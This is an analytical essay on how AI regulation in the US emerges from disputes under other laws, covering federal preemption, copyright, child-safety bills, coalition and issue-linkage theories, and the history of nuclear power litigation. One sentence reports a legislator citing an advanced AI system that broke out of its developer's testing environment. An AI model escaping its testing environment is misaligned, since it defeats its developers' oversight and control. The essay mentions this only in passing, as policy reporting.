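# Unlikely coalitions and borrowed legal frames in AI regulation

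## Proxy fights over AI and how to judge them

Much of the law that now constrains artificial intelligence (AI) came from disputes about other issues, such as copyright, privacy, jobs or children's safety. In June 2026, for example, Axios reported (*Scoop*, 2026) that the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses in exchange for Congress overriding some state AI laws.

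The June talks were a proxy fight, meaning a dispute conducted under one body of law, or for one cause, and whose outcome also settles part of how AI is governed, whether or not the participants intend it. (In company law, the phrase means a contest for shareholders' votes.) Many proxy fights rely on a borrowed legal frame, which is a law written for another purpose, such as copyright or data protection, that people now use to constrain AI. The June talks needed no such frame because they concerned new bills.

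People who worry about the most advanced AI want to know whether proxy fights make it safer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safety-relevant policy means the rules that bear on severe harm from those models: testing, security, incident reporting, outside audits, and limits on training or release. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would impose duties on frontier developers, tiered by size. These duties include model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

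The bills in the June offer are different. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scroll (Axios, *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). Such a law could help children a great deal without changing how frontier models are trained or released. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law in early December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states moving ahead without one.

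### Grievances, substitutes and bargains

Commentators often conflate three different situations. In the simplest, a party has a sincere grievance and the case happens to affect AI. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI for wrongful death after the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They told the Senate that a chatbot had encouraged him, as the journalist Nicky Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. A judgment could change how companies test chatbots, but the family doesn't need an opinion about frontier models to bring the case. The same is true of the residents of Howell Township, Michigan, more than a hundred of whom spoke against a proposed data center in September 2025. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* in the newsletter Understanding AI.

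Other parties, such as copyright owners in the United States, do want to constrain AI but use another law because no AI law exists. In March 2026 the White House told Congress to let the courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, as Law360 reported in *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Anyone who wants a say in what developers copy must therefore argue from the Copyright Act of 1976. Parties in this position have good reason to go venue shopping, which means taking the dispute to the court, agency or legislature most likely to favour their side.

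In a bargain, by contrast, the two causes need not be related. Political scientists call it issue linkage when negotiators join two separate questions to make a deal possible or impossible. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also promised to protect children and copyrights. *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, published by Tech Policy Press, interprets the promise as a political concession, made after two attempts to override the states had failed in Congress.

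A dispute can move from one of these situations to another. Parents campaigned out of grief, and their cause became a bargaining point in negotiations over state AI laws. Axios reported that children's safety groups were uncomfortable with the terms. A group's motive is also a poor guide to the effect of its campaign. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in 2023 over pay and digital replicas, and a year later it endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Mixed motives are common in such fights. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for a coalition of people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it.

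### The legal ideas

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, the fair use of a work for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching or research "is not an infringement of copyright". Courts weigh four factors, listed in a University of Rochester guide: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Developers rely on this defence when they train a model on books, articles or pictures they copied without a licence.

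Data protection law starts from the opposite presumption. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may process personal data only if it has one of six lawful bases, such as consent. A developer that collects text from the whole web can hardly get consent from everyone the text mentions, so developers tend to claim "legitimate interests" instead, a basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. If a regulator rejects the claim, it can order the developer to stop processing the data.

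Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union over pay and working conditions. US law requires the employer to negotiate in good faith, but not to agree. According to Understanding AI, the contracts that ended the 2023 Hollywood strikes gave actors control over digital replicas of themselves and a right to payment for them, and barred studios from using generative AI to replace writers. These terms bind the studios that signed the contracts, but not the companies that build the models.

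A court that finds for a plaintiff can award damages (money for harm done) or grant an injunction (an order to do something or to stop). A rich AI developer can treat damages as a cost of business and carry on, while an injunction can keep its product off the market. Many suits end in neither because the parties settle, and a settlement creates no precedent.

Preemption occurs when a federal law, or an order with the force of federal law, overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write it into a statute, or it can arise because a company cannot obey both the state and the federal rule. An executive order does much less on its own. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (December 2025) directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws,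 and the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill. None of these steps cancels a state law by itself, and Stanford CIS (2025), a center for internet law, doubted that the government could challenge every state AI law.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That is too strong as a general rule, since an agency's regulations can override state law where Congress has given the agency that power. The dispute is over whether Congress has done so for AI.

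A carve-out is a category of law that a preemption measure expressly leaves untouched. The December order lists three specific carve-outs: child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They apply only to the bill that the advisers were to draft. The instructions to the federal litigation task force have no such exceptions, so it could still have sued over a state child-safety law that the draft bill had to leave in place.

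Preemption proposals also tend to spare laws that do not single out AI. The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have removed all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research institute. A 2026 House draft more narrowly targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under either proposal, a state could lose a frontier safety statute but keep its ordinary negligence and consumer protection laws. People with complaints about AI would then have even more reason to use a borrowed legal frame.

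### Four questions

What a proxy fight did for the safety of advanced AI comes down to four questions:

1. Did it change what developers must do before they train or release a frontier model?
2. Did it create information or institutions that safety policy can use?
3. Did it displace a safety provision, or trade one away?
4. Did it give developers a reason to be less open or less careful?

The word "must" excludes voluntary measures. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that provides for testing frontier models before deployment, but Axios described the testing as voluntary. Some duties satisfy the wording but do little for safety. If courts required developers to license every book in a training set, that would be a real obligation before training, but it wouldn't show whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon. A "yes" answer therefore has to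 specify the duty.

Proxy fights often produce information and build institutions as by-products. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, and some of them reach the public. A privacy regulator that investigates a chatbot acquires staff who know how companies build one. Such expertise is scarce. Keith reported that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, questioned on a panel in December 2026 whether federal agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers had yet to define what an AI audit would measure. A case that ends with sealed documents and a confidential settlement does little to inform the public or build institutions.

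Judging whether negotiators traded away a safety provision requires comparing what was removed with what replaced it. The 2025 moratorium offered almost nothing in exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The length of any preemption also matters. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year preemption clause in the proposed federal frontier legislation, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He has proposed a state law that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

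Displacement without any trade is harder to detect, because the safety provision loses legislators' time. A draft by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan would have required certain developers to address risks before release. On June 8, Axios took the talks over the children's bills as a sign that this draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. The talks did not stop the two from introducing the FRONTIER Act six weeks later, though they may still have drawn attention away from the bill.

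A lawsuit can create bad incentives even when the plaintiff deserves to win. A company that publishes a list of its training data also shows copyright owners which works to sue over. An engineer's frank memo about a danger may become evidence in a later trial, so lawyers may advise engineers to write less. But liability also gives companies a reason to prevent the harm, so the net effect can vary from case to case. Mandatory reporting leaves companies less choice about what to disclose. Representative Erin Houchin defended the FRONTIER Act on this ground, citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said incidents like that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

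### Slowing AI down

Slowing AI down does not by itself make a proxy fight a success, though campaigners sometimes count it as one. Developers cancelled more than 25 data center projects, worth over $50 billion, after local opposition in 2025, according to figures from the news site Heatmap cited by Understanding AI. But when one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. Developers can also build abroad, and OpenAI is building a very large data center in the United Arab Emirates. Keeping a data center out of Howell Township did not require any developer to test its models differently.

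It also matters who is delayed. A lawsuit that delays a careful developer but not a careless rival could make matters worse. Some delays affect other technology. Unions have helped slow the arrival of self-driving cars in Boston, for example, which has no obvious bearing on frontier models.

There is still a serious case for delay, because people who think advanced AI could kill everyone value each additional month for research and lawmaking. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tied delay to lawmaking with a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Under such a plan, the delay is leverage for getting a law passed, and it is worth about as much as the law that eventually follows. To judge a claim that a fight slowed AI down, readers need to know which developers lost time, at what stage and for how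 long, and what anyone else did in the meantime.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on proxy fights comes from very different kinds of research. Theories of coalitions explain why groups with different aims join forces, but not how often the public benefits. Historians of earlier technology fights can follow a dispute to its end, but they have few cases, and the technologies differed from AI in many ways. Statistical studies of lobbying and parliamentary speech cover far more cases but have trouble establishing causation, since a group may lobby hard for a bill that was going to pass anyway. Experimenters avoid that problem when they randomly assign arguments to people and compare how opinions change, but a change of opinion in a survey is weak evidence of how a legislature will vote.

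Court judgments, regulators' orders and labour contracts are the best evidence of what someone must do now. But they bind only particular parties, and an appeal or the next round of negotiations can undo them. Bills show in detail what legislators were willing to trade, but most never become law. The Senate struck out the 2025 moratorium by 99 votes to one.

Coalitions' own documents need the most careful reading, since vague wording may be keeping the members together. Michaël Trazzi organised a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 for a conditional pause in AI development, but left the details of the pause open. About 200 people came, compared with closer to 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety. The turnout is good evidence that the demand was popular among activists, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed on a rule.

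What would have happened without the fight is the hardest thing to establish. For the June offer, that requires knowing which state laws the final text would have overridden, and whether Congress would have passed the children's bills, or a frontier safety bill, if nobody had tried to combine them with preemption.

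## Theories of coalitions and issue linkage

Scholars studied unlikely political alliances over liquor laws, air pollution, trade talks and peace movements long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. They disagree about what holds such alliances together. Economists tend to point to profit, and political scientists to shared beliefs or traded votes. At least one AI researcher thinks a vague word can be enough to hold an alliance together.

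### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators economics. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, recalled that many of them already knew plenty. He was more surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

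He decided that he had misread what regulators, companies and workers wanted. Regulators were trying to limit the risk of mistakes, the trouble of enforcement and the anger of legislators, and simple rules that apply to everybody were safest for them. Companies and workers wanted protection from competitors and new technology, which a costly rule could provide.

The theory's name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because they eliminated legal competition on Sundays.

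Baptists and bootleggers each supply something the other lacks. Yandle (1999) argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that Baptists make the public moral case for a rule, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. They also monitor its enforcement, which bootleggers could hardly do themselves. Bootleggers can spend part of their expected profits on politics. Yandle held that social regulation lasts when both groups want it. The two need not meet, and the Baptists can be entirely sincere.

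Baptists and bootleggers want different legal wording, though. A Baptist might gladly ban drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would lose his customers under that ban and wants only to stop legal sales. Yandle observed that bootleggers usually endorse the details of a rule, whatever they think of its principle. They also have more reason than Baptists to work on those details, because a small change in wording can decide who profits, while a campaigner who has won the principle may stop campaigning.

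Yandle's leading example was the 1977 Clean Air Act. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Low-sulphur coal from the West lost much of its advantage, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the East celebrated along with most environmental groups. Protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits to loggers, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser also had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but its quarterly profit rose 81 percent in a year.

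For AI, the theory predicts that a safety rule with industry backing will contain provisions that burden the backers' rivals. Yandle listed the usual signs: rules that specify a technology instead of a result, stricter terms for newcomers, and exemptions for existing firms. A duty to license all training data would fit the pattern, because rich developers could afford it and small ones might not. A ban on new data centers could raise the value of existing ones, much as the owl rules raised the value of private timber. Duties that grow with a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, do not fit the pattern, because they burden large developers more than small ones.

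A rule can still work when some of its supporters profit from it, as scrubbers do remove sulphur. Finding someone who profits also doesn't prove much, since almost any rule enriches somebody. Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test it. A fair test would name the likely beneficiaries, and the clauses they will seek, before legislators write the law.

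*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with experience in several administrations, found that the winning moral argument also varies dramatically from one administration to the next. One White House may therefore be receptive to restraining AI for the sake of child protection and another for the sake of workers' rights, while the same companies stand to gain in both cases.

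### Shared beliefs

The political scientist Paul Sabatier doubted that alliances of convenience last. He set out the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. By a coalition, Sabatier meant legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their work for years. He sorted their beliefs by how hard they are to change:

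- Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature and values, such as how to weigh liberty against security. People change them about as rarely as they change religion.
- Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to a whole policy area. They cover how serious a problem is, what causes it, and whether markets or governments should deal with it.
- Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as the size of a fine or an agency's budget. People revise these fairly readily.

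Policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Under pressure, members will give up a secondary position before a core one. Two groups that share only a secondary aim will therefore drift apart once they have won or lost it, and either may trade it away earlier to protect something it cares about more. Sabatier expected allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so when policy core beliefs divide the two sides of a major dispute.

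SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of SB 1047 illustrates the distinction. The actors' union believes performers should control the use of their likenesses and be paid for it. Many AI safety groups believe a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. These beliefs are compatible, but neither implies the other, so a joint endorsement of one bill is agreement at the secondary level. Sabatier's framework gives little reason to expect the union to attend the next hearing on frontier models unless likenesses or jobs are at stake there.

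An alliance between parents' groups and AI safety groups might last longer if both came to believe that no company should release a powerful AI product before outsiders have tested it. That is a belief about the whole policy area. Establishing whether both groups hold it would take more evidence than their signatures on a joint letter.

The framework is hard to apply to young policy areas, where people are still working out what they believe and whom they agree with. Mass politics over AI in the United States is only a few years old. A short-lived alliance in that period could mean that its members shared only secondary aims, or that beliefs and alliances in the field were still forming.

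### Trading one issue for another

Groups that share no beliefs can still make a deal. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, distinguished two reasons to link separate issues. A country that is strong in one area may use its power there to win concessions in another, as seemed to happen in most of the well-known cases of the time. Two countries may also link issues because each cares more about a different one, so both gain from the exchange, as in ordinary trade.

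*Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) focuses more on how negotiators come to see issues as connected. It distinguishes tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated issues for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which they have come to see the issues as parts of one problem. New knowledge can turn separate issues into one, so the scope of a negotiation may change as people learn. On this account, joining preemption to children's online safety is tactical. A law that required testing chatbots for harm to children and frontier models for help with weapons could be a substantive linkage if legislators saw both problems as failures to test before release.

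Haas thought that negotiators could package issues too early. In the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, poorer countries insisted on settling everything from fishing to seabed mining together. Haas called this premature because the subjects had little in common beyond involving the sea. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) rejects that judgement. Later events partly support both views. The talks produced a convention in 1982 that most countries eventually joined, but the United States refused to sign because of the terms on seabed mining.

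*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues and the list of parties as things that negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create a deal where none was possible, improve an existing one, benefit only the stronger side, or destroy the deal. The result depends on how much each party whose consent is needed gains on one issue compared with what it loses on the other.

### A worked example

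Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs, one allied with the AI industry, one with child-safety groups and one with AI safety groups. A measure needs the votes of two blocs to pass, and a bloc votes for a measure only if it gains from it. The invented numbers below show how much each bloc gains or loses.

| Measure | Industry | Child-safety groups | AI safety groups | Total | Blocs in favour |
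|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | +4 | −1 | −6 | −3 | 1 (fails) |
| Child-safety law | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 | 1 (fails) |
| Preemption and child-safety law | +3 | +2 | −6 | −1 | 2 (passes) |
| Frontier testing | −2 | 0 | +5 | +3 | 1 (fails) |
| Frontier testing and child-safety law | −3 | +3 | +5 | +5 | 2 (passes) |

Preemption fails alone because only industry wants it. The child-safety law also fails alone, since AI safety groups gain nothing from it and don't vote for it. The two measures pass as a package because industry accepts a loss of 1 to gain 4, and child-safety groups accept a loss of 1 to gain 3. The three blocs end up worse off overall than if nothing had passed, because AI safety groups lose 6, more than the other two gain, and votes don't reflect the size of a loss.

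If a requirement to test frontier models replaces preemption, the same procedure gives the opposite result for safety. Only the AI safety groups support the testing requirement on its own. Joined to the child-safety law, it passes over industry's objection, and the total is +5. Linkage can therefore remove a safety rule or enact one, depending on who first makes the child-safety groups an acceptable offer. If both packages were offered, those groups would prefer the one with testing, by 3 to 2.

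AI safety groups can also defend against preemption without a testing bill, by voting for the child-safety law on its own. They are indifferent to that law, but passing it gives child-safety groups 3 instead of the 2 they would get from the preemption package, which leaves preemption without a second bloc. The defence could still fail, because industry gains 3 from its package and could give up some of that gain to offer a stronger child-safety law.

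Linkage can also defeat a good bargain. Someone could add a legal shield against parents' lawsuits to the package of testing and child safety. If the shield is worth +2 to industry and −4 to child-safety groups, those groups now lose 1 overall and withdraw. Industry still loses 1, so it also votes no. The bill fails although its total value is +3, and whoever proposed the shield has defeated it without voting against child safety or testing.

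Mutual gain is less assured in a legislature than in diplomacy. A country can usually refuse to sign a treaty, so a deal must leave every member at least as well off as it would be outside. Even so, Keohane (1982) warned in *The demand for international regimes* that outsiders' losses can exceed members' gains. In a legislature, the losers can't opt out because the majority's law binds them too.

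Economists' standard reply to such losses is that the losers could in principle pay the winners to drop the deal. In the preemption package, the winners gain 5 between them and AI safety groups lose 6, so such a payment could leave everyone better off. Keohane, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, wrote that this kind of bargaining requires clear legal liability, perfect information and no cost of striking a deal. Politics doesn't meet those conditions, and nobody may lawfully buy legislators' votes, so the losers have to offer a rival package instead of a payment.

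The table also assumes that the values can be added together. That would be wrong if the preemption clause overrode state child-safety laws stronger than the new federal one, because child-safety groups would then lose more from preemption than the table shows and might refuse the deal.

### Making the link hold

Suppose the legislature votes on preemption first, and industry promises to support the child-safety law afterwards. Once industry has preemption, the child-safety law would only make it worse off by 1, so it has an incentive to break its promise. If the order were reversed, the child-safety groups would have the same incentive. To avoid this, both measures need to be in one bill, or in two bills that take effect only together.

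Christina Davis found evidence of the same problem in trade talks. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) examines 267 cases of US negotiations with Japan or the European Union over particular farm products between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places fought hard against imports, while manufacturers had little reason to care about beef or rice. But when negotiators tied farm trade to industrial trade, manufacturers who wanted foreign markets had to push for farm reform too.

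Linking issues worked best when domestic groups believed the link was real. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s ended in ten agreements from which governments could pick and choose, so exporters could gain without any change to farm policy. From 1986 the Uruguay Round treated everything as a single package. Latin American governments walked out of a 1990 meeting to show that they would accept nothing without farm reform, and a year later the head of the trade organisation put all the parts into one draft. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports, and the European Union agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 percent.

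Davis found that a strong formal link between sectors made major liberalisation more likely in both Japan and Europe. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, added case studies of why governments chose to link issues and how domestic lobbying then changed. Their reasons matter because governments may link issues when they already expect to succeed, which would make linkage look more powerful than it is. *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014) points out that states add and drop issues to shift a bargain in their own favour.

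The United States has also long combined issues in trade negotiations to win support at home, according to the political scientist Boram Lee. Applied to AI, Davis's results suggest that a promise to address frontier safety in a later bill is worth much less than a clause on it in the current one.

Bundling also has drawbacks. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers of the theory stressed the added expense of negotiating several matters at once. More issues bring in more committees, more lobbyists and more chances for somebody to object. A bill on one subject is easier to finish than a package, which can run out of time even if it would pass on its merits.

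### Choosing where to fight

All these bargains take place in one legislature. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how policy changes through venue shopping, in which people take an issue to a different institution. A settled policy, they argued, usually rests on a friendly institution and a favourable public image. Opponents attack both together by looking for a court, agency, state or congressional committee that sees the matter differently, and describing the issue in terms that fall under its authority. Critics of American nuclear power did this when they took their case from a federal agency sympathetic to the industry to state governments and the courts, and shifted the debate from technical progress to danger.

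One such move can lead to others. Success in one venue attracts publicity, which changes the issue's image and encourages other institutions to claim a share of it. Baumgartner and Jones therefore expected long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. If Congress passes nothing on AI, their theory predicts more activity in state legislatures, courts and agencies, followed by an industry effort to bring the issue back to Washington.

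A new venue also limits what its users can ask for. A copyright judge can't order safety tests, so people who want them must hope that a ruling moves politicians. In Davis's trade data, a ruling that a farm policy broke international trade rules was the most important factor in whether Japan opened the market, but such rulings had no significant effect in Europe. Davis suggested that a ruling gave Japanese leaders a legitimate reason to overrule their farmers, while Europe had a competing commitment to its common farm policy. A court defeat for an AI developer could likewise help legislators who already want to act, but do little where legislators see AI as a national project that takes priority.

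### Joining causes and blurring words

The sociologists David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford examined how campaigners persuade people to see two causes as one in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986). A frame, in this sense, is the interpretation people use to decide what a problem is and who is to blame. Frame bridging connects groups whose frames are already compatible but that have had no contact or shared organisation. Frame extension is more demanding because a movement must widen its own aims to include something that potential supporters care about.

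This difference suggests that a campaign telling parents and AI safety researchers that companies release products before testing them should recruit people fairly easily, because it is bridging two groups that already think so. Asking AI safety researchers to oppose data centers over water use is extending their frame, and should meet more resistance from those who think the issue is a distraction.

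People frame AI in many ways. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They found three main debates, over how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, including whether to slow it down. Someone who sees AI as a mere tool and someone who fears a new kind of mind could both agree to slow it down. The study identifies these frames but doesn't test whether bridging them produces a working coalition.

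Such agreement may rest on a misunderstanding. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) described an alliance that grows because its members use one word for different things. He had asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness", and remembered 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and the sense of where one's body is. When he told people what others had answered, more than 80 percent seemed surprised. Nearly all the people he interviewed valued what they meant by the word, so they could agree that consciousness matters.

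The more meanings a word covers, the more people can rally to it. Defining the word would split them into smaller groups, so such an alliance survives only if its members avoid defining it, whether on purpose or from habit. Critch named "safety" and "alignment" as other words that might work this way, but did not argue the case. A parent may take "AI safety" to mean that a chatbot won't encourage self-harm, a security official may think of stolen models, and a researcher may fear losing control of a system.

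His evidence is thin because he held the conversations informally over ten years, took few notes and reported the answers from memory. One reader who reviewed the post marked it down for its method but still found the idea plausible. The idea does clearly predict that a coalition for "safe AI" should be largest when it publishes principles and should shrink when somebody drafts a bill with definitions.

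### Where the predictions conflict

Yandle thought that rules backed by both moral campaigners and profit-seekers were unusually durable, while Sabatier expected alliances of convenience, whose partners share no core beliefs, to break up. Both could be right about the same law, since a statute can outlive the coalition that passed it. They differ on what happens when the law comes up for amendment. Yandle's theory predicts that both groups will return to defend it, because the profits and the moral cause remain, while Sabatier's predicts that a partner with only a secondary interest in the law will do nothing or give it up in exchange for something else.

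Critch's theory conflicts with the theory of issue linkage on how precise bill text affects a coalition. In Critch's theory, a shared word holds the coalition together, so precise text should break it up. Issue linkage treats the coalition as a trade, which precise text should strengthen because each member can see what it will get and hold the others to the bargain. A published bill therefore helps test which kind of coalition produced it.

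Scholars also disagree about whether campaigners want one national law. Yandle argued that industry prefers uniform federal rules to unpredictable judges, and that environmentalists prefer them too, because lobbying Congress is easier than lobbying fifty state legislatures. By that logic, AI developers and safety advocates should both favour a federal statute. Baumgartner and Jones give advocates a reason to resist a statute that stops states from passing their own laws, since advocates may need another venue when they lose in Congress. Their position could depend on what the statute contains and how much they trust Congress to update it.

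For frontier safety, the most important conflict between these theories is over what happens after a victory on another issue. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a successful child-safety law to damage AI's public image and make further regulation easier. In the worked example, the law makes further regulation harder, because child-safety groups gain nothing from frontier testing once they have their law, and the testing bill loses the partner it needed to pass.

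## Earlier technology fights

The fight over nuclear power has left the richest record of the earlier technology fights. American opponents challenged reactors under environmental and energy law, while the federal government kept control of reactor safety.

### Environmental review for reactors

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Many of its critics were residents who objected to a reactor near their homes, and some were scientists worried about radiation. Tony Boyle, the head of the coal miners' union, attacked the "atomic energy monsters in Washington", according to *Environmental Law and Litigation* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975. Boyle was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, since coal competed with nuclear power.

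The most important lawsuit grew out of a complaint about warm water. Power plants take in water for cooling and usually return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused to regulate this because, it argued, the law gave it authority only over radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, the AEC also feared that nuclear plants would be at a disadvantage against coal plants if they alone had to pay for cooling equipment.

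The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, gave the critics a way round this refusal. It required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions and to write a detailed statement about them. Environmental groups had planned to sue over the warm water from two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, warned that a major suit could be extremely costly and advised them to petition the AEC under the new Act first. The AEC turned them down and issued general rules on environmental review in December 1970. The groups then sued over those rules, which extended the dispute from Calvert Cliffs to the licensing of reactors nationwide.

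In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for applying the National Environmental Policy Act unlawful in four respects. The commission required its hearing boards to consider environmental issues only if someone raised them. It barred environmental issues other than radiation from any hearing announced before March 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect. It accepted other agencies' certificates as proof that a plant would do no serious environmental harm. It also refused to consider design changes or a pause at plants already under construction. The court did not forbid any reactor. It said the Act set strict procedures but might not require a particular result.

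The AEC had a respectable argument on water quality. The Act's Senate sponsor, Henry Jackson, had said that a licensing agency would not need to write a detailed statement on the subject if a state had certified the plant. The court dismissed this history as "meager", although the Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) judged the AEC's interpretation of the clause reasonable too. Roisman later attributed the sympathetic panel of judges to "the luck of the draw".

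The AEC did not appeal. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, an account from the time, counted 97 planned reactors whose permits or licences now needed a fuller review. The AEC's head of regulation hoped sixty extra specialists could limit delays to six months, while others expected licensing to stop for up to a year. In 1972 Congress gave the AEC the power, for about a year, to issue temporary operating licences without the review, as Linda Cohen (1979) noted in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*. At Calvert Cliffs itself, the AEC allowed construction to continue because stopping would have been very expensive.

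The groups largely got the protection they had wanted for the water. By 1971 most nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems. Congress also gave the AEC authority over thermal pollution. Utilities had found that lawsuits, delays and a bad reputation cost them more than cooling towers. Many had decided to add cooling systems before the court ruled, so the threat of litigation probably mattered more than the judgment.

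The ruling had a smaller effect on reactor safety. The AEC's revised rules required a utility's environmental statement to discuss the consequences of possible accidents, which the AEC sorted into nine classes. Class nine covered accidents worse than the plant's design allowed for, which were the ones people feared most. Utilities could leave these out because the AEC considered them too improbable.

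Experiments at an AEC test site had meanwhile raised a more serious safety question. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers drained a small model of a reactor core and then injected emergency cooling water. About 90 percent of the water escaped through the break that had drained the core. The result was not conclusive, because the model was only nine inches long and a real core was 144. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep it quiet and withheld it even from the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear power. At the time, utilities wanted faster licences, critics were opposing several new reactors, and the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for a new reactor design. Any regulator in that position has a reason to hide bad news that opponents could use, but the AEC also had another reason because it promoted nuclear power.

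The secrecy failed. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the AEC's interim cooling standards inadequate, and the AEC held public hearings on them. In 1973 it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for reactor fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The critics won this safety rule by arguing directly about safety.

### An economic reason for a halt

In 1976 California's legislature barred the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. The legislature offered the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that cited the danger to people and land. Voters rejected the measure. Two electric utilities sued over the law, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode it.

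They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983). The Court reasoned as follows:

1. Congress can override state law not only expressly or through a conflict, but also by taking over a whole field of regulation.
2. The Atomic Energy Act does not say that states must allow nuclear plants. Congress gave federal regulators control over radiation safety but left states their traditional authority over whether a plant is needed, what it costs and how the land is used.
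3. The federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers it expressly gave the states. A state halt for safety reasons would therefore be invalid. It would also contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could continue while the waste problem remained unsolved.
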